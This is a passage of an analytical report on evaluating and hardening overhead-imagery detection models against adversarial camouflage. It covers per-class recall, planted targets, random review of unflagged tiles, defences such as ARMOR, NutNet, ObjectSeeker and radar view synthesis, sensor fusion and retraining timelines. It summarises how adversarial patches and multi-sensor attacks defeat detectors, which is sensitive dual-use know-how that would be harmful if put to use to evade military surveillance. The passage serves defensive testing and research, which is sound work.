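A useful test report first states how much access the attacker had, since "the model resisted attack" could describe a test by an expert with a full copy of the software or by a novice with no access to it. White-box tests, which give the attacker full access to the model, show how much damage an attacker could do if the model leaked. Tests with less access give a better idea of what a particular adversary could do now.

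Testers then have to choose a threshold for each model, and they should compare models at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose they hide 100 trucks. Model A flags 70 of them and model B flags 60, but model A produces 50 false alarms per 1,000 empty tiles, compared with ten for model B. When the testers increase model A's threshold until it also produces ten, it flags only 45 trucks. Testers can set each model's threshold on clean images, at the number of false alarms that analysts can handle, and leave it there during the attack. They should also report any extra false alarms that the attack causes.

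Each model should process the same vehicles in at least three conditions:

- unaltered
- under an ordinary cover or random pattern of the same size
- under the computed pattern

If recall is 90 percent for an uncovered truck, 75 percent for a truck partly covered with an ordinary pattern, and 40 percent for one partly covered with a pattern computed to fool the detector, then covering the truck accounts for 15 points of the loss and the computed pattern accounts for the other 35. The test with the ordinary pattern also measures the effect of ordinary concealment, which RAND expects a real opponent to prefer.

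Physical trials have to follow digital ones, because digital results predict physical results poorly. SABER's designers list viewing angle, light, weather and glare among the things that can keep a patch from working outdoors. Testers should vary these conditions and count separate passes rather than video frames. A model that flags all of 20 altered launchers could have a true recall of only 86 percent, by the formula applied earlier to the 21 photographs of model vehicles. To show with the same 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 99 percent, testers would need 299 independent trials without a miss.

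The last comparison is with analysts who read the same images unaided. It shows which equipment is hidden from everyone and which is missed only by the software. Testers need to compare the results truck by truck, because totals don't show which trucks were found. If analysts and the model each find 60 of 100 altered trucks, they may have found the same 60, or the analysts may have seen all 40 that the model missed. A second group of analysts, assigned at random, could read the images with the model's output to show how many of its misses people would catch in practice.

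### How an average hides a lost class

A test set contains 980 trucks and 20 missile launchers, and the model flags 90 percent of each. Then an adversary finds a way to hide launchers, and the model misses all 20 but does as well as ever on trucks:

overall recall = (882 + 0) ÷ 1,000 = 88.2 percent

The model no longer finds any of the objects the agency most wants to know about, but recall has fallen by less than two points, which looks like ordinary variation between tests.

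Giving each class equal weight helps only if there are few classes. If trucks and launchers were the only classes, losing one completely would lower the average from 90 to 45 percent, an obvious drop. With 62 classes, as in xView, the same loss would lower it only to 88.5 percent. Armory can report average precision for each class, but its published xView table gives only the mean, so readers cannot tell which objects the patches hid. Armory's backdoor tests do record accuracy separately for the class the attacker has chosen.

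An agency should therefore set a minimum recall for each class that matters and collect enough examples to measure it. This is difficult for rare equipment. Twenty launchers are too few to measure recall precisely, and even that many would be hard to find in most test collections.

### Known targets planted in service

A model that passes every test before deployment can still miss targets hidden by a kind of camouflage that the tests didn't include. An agency can therefore keep testing the model in service, using targets whose locations it already knows. For instance, an army could park its own launchers on a training ground under various covers, and the agency could process the satellite images in the usual way without warning the analysts. Suppose 50 launchers are hidden this way over a year. If the model flags 30 of them and analysts find another eight by eye, the model's recall is 60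 percent and the agency as a whole finds 76 percent. Unlike a test of the model alone, this also catches errors in ranking or merging detections.

Foreign satellites can photograph the same training ground, so a field test might show opponents which covers work. Adding old images of confirmed sites to the analysts' queue, or pasting vehicles into new images, would be cheaper and more private. Pasted vehicles may have telltale edges that make them easier for a model to find, which would inflate the model's test results. Someone also has to record every planted image and remove it before it reaches a shared database. Otherwise a test could create the sort of false entry that misleads targeting staff.

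Planted targets test the software only against tricks that the testers know about. To discover other tricks, people have to look at images in which the software found nothing.

### Reading unflagged tiles at random

Suppose analysts read a random 5 percent of the unflagged tiles after every satellite pass, and notice 80 percent of the activity in the tiles they read. For one hidden site, the chance of discovery on each pass is

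0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4 percent

and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 passes. At one usable image every three days, that is 75 days. The average conceals a wide spread. There is an even chance of finding the site within 17 passes, but a 36 percent chance that it is still hidden after 25, and it takes 74 passes to reach a 95 percent chance of discovery.

These figures assume that passes are independent, meaning that analysts draw a fresh random sample each time and that missing the site on one pass does not make them more likely to miss it on the next. The second condition is doubtful. If the 80 percent means that four sites in five are obvious to any analyst and the fifth is invisible to all of them, analysts will find the obvious ones after an average of 20 passes and never find the other. Using different analysts, or images from another angle, would make the passes more independent.

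Analysts could instead read every tile in rotation, one-twentieth on each pass. They would find a site after 15.5 passes on average, because they would read every tile at least once every 20 passes. But an adversary who learned the schedule could move the launcher when its tile was due to be read, so an agency that uses rotation should at least keep the order secret.

Random reading is much better at revealing a widespread failure than at finding a single site. If an adversary has used the same paint at 100 sites, analysts can expect to find about four on the first pass, and the chance that they find none is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7 percent. One discovery may be enough, because engineers can then retrain the model on the new paint and run it over the archive to look for the rest.

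The agency can also use the sample to estimate the model's recall in service. Suppose the model flags 300 tiles with real activity, and analysts who sample 4 percent of the unflagged tiles find activity in four. Those four represent about 4 ÷ 0.04 = 100 missed tiles, so recall is roughly 300 ÷ 400 = 75 percent. With only four finds, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 92 percent. The agency would need to combine samples from many places before concluding that a model accredited at 90 percent had got worse.

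In the earlier example, a model flagged 500 of 10,000 tiles, so having analysts check a 5 percent sample of the other 9,500 would add 475 tiles and nearly double the number they read. An agency could sample more heavily where a miss would matter most. If analysts read half the unflagged tiles around a few missile bases, the chance of finding a hidden site there rises to 40 percent per pass, and the average wait falls to two and a half passes. They would still have to sample everywhere else, because an adversary could otherwise park the launcher in a quarry whose tiles nobody reads.

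## How screening systems are hardened

When a screening model misses patched vehicles, engineers can change how they train it, block out suspicious parts of an image before the model processes it, or check one kind of sensor against another. Any of these defenses may fail against a disguise that nobody expected, and the agency then depends on how quickly it can retrain the model.

### Training against worst-case patterns

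The standard way to make a model resist attack is adversarial training, a contest between two programs. One searches for the pattern that causes the current model the most error. The other adjusts the model to give the right answer despite that pattern. The first program then has to search again, because the model has changed. If θ stands for the model's internal values and δ for a pattern, the contest is

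minimise over θ: average over training images of [maximum over allowed δ of error(θ, image + δ, correct label)]

The patterns allowed in training largely determine which attacks the model learns to resist. Training only on faint changes to every pixel gives the model no examples of a bright sheet on a truck's roof.

Adversarial training may never stabilize, because each competing program's best move keeps changing. A shortage of training images makes the instability worse. *ARMOR*, an August 2026 paper on overhead car detectors, reports that adversarial training on its few hundred images was so unstable that the researchers left the results out. It also cites an earlier detector that lost 36 percent of its average precision on ordinary images after such training. With a loss that large, an agency might miss more unaltered launchers than an adversary could hide.

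The paper's method, also called ARMOR, pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars in the training images instead of searching for the worst pattern. This teaches the model that a car with something on its roof is still a car. The method also blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the model cannot rely on the road or nearby buildings. A model trained only on such images tends to report anything that isn't black as a car, so a last round of training mixes the full images back in. The method needs no extra labelling because the boxes around the cars already exist.

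The researchers added these steps one at a time and attacked each version with a patch designed against it. Random patches raised the cars' average confidence score from 0.14 to 0.25. Blacking out the background raised it to 0.59 but caused false alarms that cut average precision from 92 to 30 percent. Mixing the full images back in raised average precision to 97 percent and the confidence score to 0.62.

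### Results with and without knowledge of the defence

The main test used 780 training frames and 63 test frames from video of the Adelaide side street where Du and colleagues had tried their printed patterns. The attacker computed one patch against the original detector, to see whether it would transfer to the defended one, and a second, informed patch with full access to the model in use. The table gives the detector's average confidence score for the cars.

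| Model | No patch | Transferred patch | Informed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Best score among four other defences | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

On unpatched cars, the method scored 0.04 lower than ordinary training, which is harmless at a threshold of 0.5. The comparison may overstate how well the other defences work, because their informed attacker knew the detector but did not design the patch to get past the added defence.

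The system still misses some cars at an average score of 0.62. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they followed a bell curve, about 27 percent would fall below 0.5. The most effective variation of the informed attack that the researchers tried lowered the average to 0.48.

On this street, lowering the threshold might have worked nearly as well as the new training. With ordinary training, the informed patch cut the cars' average score to 0.14, but average precision was still 95 percent, so little else in the picture scored higher than the cars. ARMOR's average precision was 97 percent. A search of a whole region would include far more objects that score above 0.14, so ARMOR's higher scores for cars should help more there.

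The method also worked on 541 drone images of a car park. Cars with the informed patch averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training. With a printed patch on a real car, the average was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary training.

ARMOR lowered scores for unpatched vehicles more on unfamiliar images. When the researchers filmed moving toy cars without retraining the models, the ordinarily trained detector gave unpatched cars an average score of 0.95, while ARMOR gave them 0.65. Given the spread the paper reports, roughly three in ten of ARMOR's scores would fall below the threshold. The researchers suspect that blur changes the car's appearance, which their training teaches the model to rely on. An agency using the method would have to monitor its recall on ordinary vehicles whenever it started buying images from a new satellite.

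These tests covered patches on and around cars, filmed from a fairly low altitude. They do not show whether the training helps against a fully repainted truck, and the training does nothing about decoys. It might even make the model worse at detecting a launcher under a net, because the best evidence there may be the tracks and vehicles outside the bounding box, which the training teaches the model to ignore.

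### Covering suspected patches

Without changing the detector, engineers can add software that finds patches and paints over them before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences of this general kind on pictures of people, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. With no defence, average precision was 31 percent. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77 percent, and to 56 percent in its worst case.

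The software that located patches most accurately did not restore the most detections. A defence called PAD did almost as well as NutNet in digital images, but with printed patches it sometimes misidentified people as patches and covered them up. In a screening system, the same error would hide an unaltered truck that the detector would otherwise have found. PAD also needed about 30 seconds per image, so one computer would take about three and a half days to process 10,000 tiles.

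Natural-looking patches did less damage when no defence was used, leaving average precision above 70 percent, but six of the defences were generally less effective against them. Those six changed average precision by between −6 and +13 points, compared with gains of 11 to 43 points against a strong conventional patch. Zheng and colleagues found that the natural-looking patches differed from the others in their overall statistics, so software trained to recognise typical patches missed them.

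*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes defences without a proof as easily compromised by adaptive attacks. The benchmark's results were more mixed. PAD held up fairly well, while a faster defence called SAC failed easily. But PAD did poorly on images taken from above. In an example from the Adelaide street, it found only one of two patches, perhaps because construction sites and other clutter made a smooth patch look normal.

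Software that covers adversarial patches in an image has nothing to cover if the adversary uses a camouflage net or edits the image file without adding a patch. If a pattern covers the whole vehicle, the software hides the vehicle along with the pattern.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated size and shape can defeat it on particular test images. *PatchCURE* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 61.6 percent for its defence of models that label whole pictures, against a square patch covering 2 percent of the pixels. No such patch can push accuracy on the test images below 61.6 percent, whatever the patch's design or position.

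*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends object detectors against adversarial patches. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same with the other side, making 120 runs in all. A patch that lies wholly in the blacked-out part cannot affect the result of that run.

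To certify an object, the software checks every place the patch could be. For each one, at least one of the 120 images must exclude the patch and still show enough of the object for the detector to find it. The calculation doesn't use the patch's colours, so the proof holds for any pattern, including new ones.

The proof assumes one patch, and the main tests assume that it covers 1 percent of the image. The table shows the share of objects in everyday photographs that one detector was guaranteed to find when set to find 80 percent of objects in unaltered images.

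| Patches | Far from the object | Close to it | On it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, covering 1% of the image | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Two, covering 0.5% each | 51.7% | 24.6% | 5.1% |

Splitting the same area between two patches removed most of the guarantee for patches on the object, though Xiang and colleagues tested that case on only 200 images. The guarantee is also loose, because a detection counts if it overlaps any part of the object and has the right label. The defence lowers average precision on ordinary images by only about one point. Its main burden is computation, because the detector has to run on all 120 images, and allowing for two patches raises that number to several thousand.

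Nobody appears to have published a test of a certified patch defence on overhead imagery, and the assumptions behind these defences suit such imagery poorly. In a tile 640 pixels wide, a square patch covering 1 percent of the area is 64 pixels wide, or 19 metres at xView's resolution, which is enough to cover a truck. The lines would be about 21 pixels apart and a truck about eight pixels wide, so a mask that removed a patch on the roof would usually remove most of the truck. Enlarging the tile would allow finer masks but would not add detail.

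Certification also requires images with the objects already marked. An agency can use it to judge how much to trust the defence in general, but not to determine whether a particular empty-looking tile contains a launcher.

Defences without a proven guarantee can still do better in practice than those with one. In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, a single patch cut average precision to 32 percent. ObjectSeeker, which has a limited guarantee, restored it to 69 percent, and NutNet, which has none, restored it to 87 percent. An agency would have to choose between ObjectSeeker's guarantee and NutNet's higher score, which a better-informed attacker might sharply reduce.

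### Voting on invented radar views

The closest recent result from overhead imagery is *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which builds on randomised smoothing. In randomised smoothing, software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. This can provide a guarantee against slight changes spread over the whole image.

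Smoothing with noise worked badly on 500 cropped SAR images of ten types of vehicle. An attack on the image file cut the undefended model's accuracy from 90 to 18 percent. With faint noise, accuracy under attack was still only 19 percent. Noise ten times stronger degraded the images so much that accuracy was 20 percent even without an attack.

Brignac and colleagues therefore replaced the noise with a generative model that redraws the vehicle as radar might record it from other angles. A vote across ten of these views gave 95 percent accuracy on ordinary images and 96 percent under the same attack. When the attack imitated three extra points of radar reflection on the vehicle, accuracy was 86 percent with the defence and 31 percent without it.

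These are measured results rather than a proof, and the attacks were standard ones, apparently not designed to counter the view generator. The model also only had to classify a vehicle already centred in the image. A good decoy would probably pass, because the software generates every view from the same image of the decoy and adds no new evidence. ICEYE recommended a real second image from another angle because it does add evidence.

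### Combining optical, radar and signals data

A printed patch does not fool a radar satellite or a radio receiver, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend combining optical images, synthetic aperture radar and signals intelligence (intercepted radio traffic and other emissions). In their scenario, software compares the detections from all three and people review the result.

A screening system that uses several sensors needs a rule for what counts as a detection when they disagree. Suppose there are 100 launchers and 10,000 empty sites. Each sensor's model finds 80 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm at 2 percent of the empty sites, and the models' errors are independent. The adversary then paints the launchers, which reduces the share the optical model finds to 10 percent. Later the adversary also keeps the crews off the radio, which reduces the signals model's share to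 10 percent.

| Rule for a detection | Found, no disguise | Found, with paint | Found, with paint and radio silence | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sensors agree | 51 | 6 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| At least two agree | 90 | 67 | 15 | 12 |
| Any one sensor | 99 | 96 | 84 | 588 |

If all three sensors must agree, an adversary only has to hide from one, and the agency misses half the launchers even when nobody disguises them. If any one sensor is enough, paint makes little difference, but analysts have to check nearly six false alarms for every real launcher, and decoys would add more. Requiring two of the three to agree seems a good compromise if the adversary can evade only one sensor, but it can easily evade a second by staying off the radio.

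Zhang and colleagues warn against simple voting for a similar reason, citing a March 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test vehicle with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to RAND's reading of the official investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Uber's software did not take a vote, and seems to have trusted whichever sensor reported something at each moment.

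The software also changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Investigators reported that a later version, which kept the positions when the label changed, would have prevented the collision.

RAND advises keeping a running record of each object and attaching every new detection to it, whatever the label. For example, a radar model might label an object at a quarry "vehicle" on Monday, and an optical model might label an object at the same spot "shed" on Thursday. A voting system could discard both detections, while a running record would show that something arrived there and that the labels differ, which could give an analyst reason to look.

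RAND also suggests a cheaper version for a single sensor, in which software enlarges and shrinks each image and runs models suited to the different scales. The desert trial showed that patches are sensitive to scale, so RAND considers it extremely unlikely that one patch would work at every scale. RAND did not test this, and resizing would do little against a plain net or paint.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

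By 2022, when RAND wrote that computed attacks were limited to one type of sensor, researchers had already extended them to two in self-driving cars. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on driving systems, lists a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues on physical objects that neither a camera nor a laser scanner detects, and a 2024 paper, "Fusion is Not Enough". *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack, also from 2024, that uses a single object against camera, laser scanner and radar together.

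As recently as October 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) stated that nobody had yet systematically tested how well combined camera and radar systems resist attack. It set out to do so with eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar. All of this work concerns sensors on a car, which see the same object at close range and at the same time. Camera and radar satellites may pass hours apart, so an object that has to fool both from different angles is probably harder to design. But an army can use simpler methods, such as a metal-skinned decoy to fool both sensors or a solid shed with a metal roof to hide a launcher from both.

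How engineers combine the sensors also affects how easily a system can be fooled. In Armory's test of a single model that took both optical and radar images, altering either image was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Using a separate model for each sensor and combining their detections at the end avoids that particular weakness, because an altered optical image cannot affect the radar model's detections.

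### How fast an agency can repair a model

None of these defences would necessarily have worked against tyres on bombers or stripes on trucks, so an agency also has to notice new disguises and retrain its screening system. RAND estimates that developing a fix takes days to weeks, not counting the time needed to notice the disguise, and that training people in new procedures takes weeks more.

Noticing can easily take longer than everything else together. With analysts reading a random 5 percent of unflagged tiles, an agency would need 75 days on average to find a single hidden site in the earlier example. Suppose it then spends five days labelling images, ten days retraining and testing, and one day installing the new model:

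75 + 5 + 10 + 1 = 91 days

Doubling the number of tiles that analysts read would save more than five weeks, compared with about a week from doing the labelling, retraining and testing twice as fast.

RAND's comparison with wartime radar suggests another way to save time, because responding quickly in that case meant withdrawing a defeated device as well as replacing it. Withdrawal is easy to overlook with software, because a model that misses repainted launchers keeps running. But as soon as an analyst finds a launcher the model missed, the agency can stop treating unflagged tiles in that area as empty and have people examine them, weeks before the new model is ready.

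Retraining works best against disguises that engineers already have examples of. RAND's radar model recovered almost completely from reflectors, but the team had retrained and tested it on the same kind of reflector in the same place. Retraining on many known disguises can also help against a new one, though an agency can't count on it. Zheng and colleagues took three defences that cover up patches and retrained them on a wide collection of patches, then tested them on a design outside that collection. Average precision rose from 4 to 71 percent with one defence and from 52 to 73 percent with another, but only from 18 to 22 percent with the third.

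In a RAND test, splitting the training images among three models made each one easier to attack, because each had less to learn from. RAND wanted to keep two models in reserve so that it could respond faster if an adversary stole the one in use. Under a black-box attack, the three models' accuracy was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the images.

Approval can also take longer than the repair. If every retrained model had to repeat something like NGA's 90-day validation, a disguise that engineers could counter in two weeks would keep working for another three months. Skipping the tests would be risky, because retraining can make a model worse at something else or introduce a backdoor. An agency could instead run the old and new models together during testing and show analysts the detections from both. Analysts would have more false alarms to check,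 but a fault in the new model would not remove anything the old one had found.
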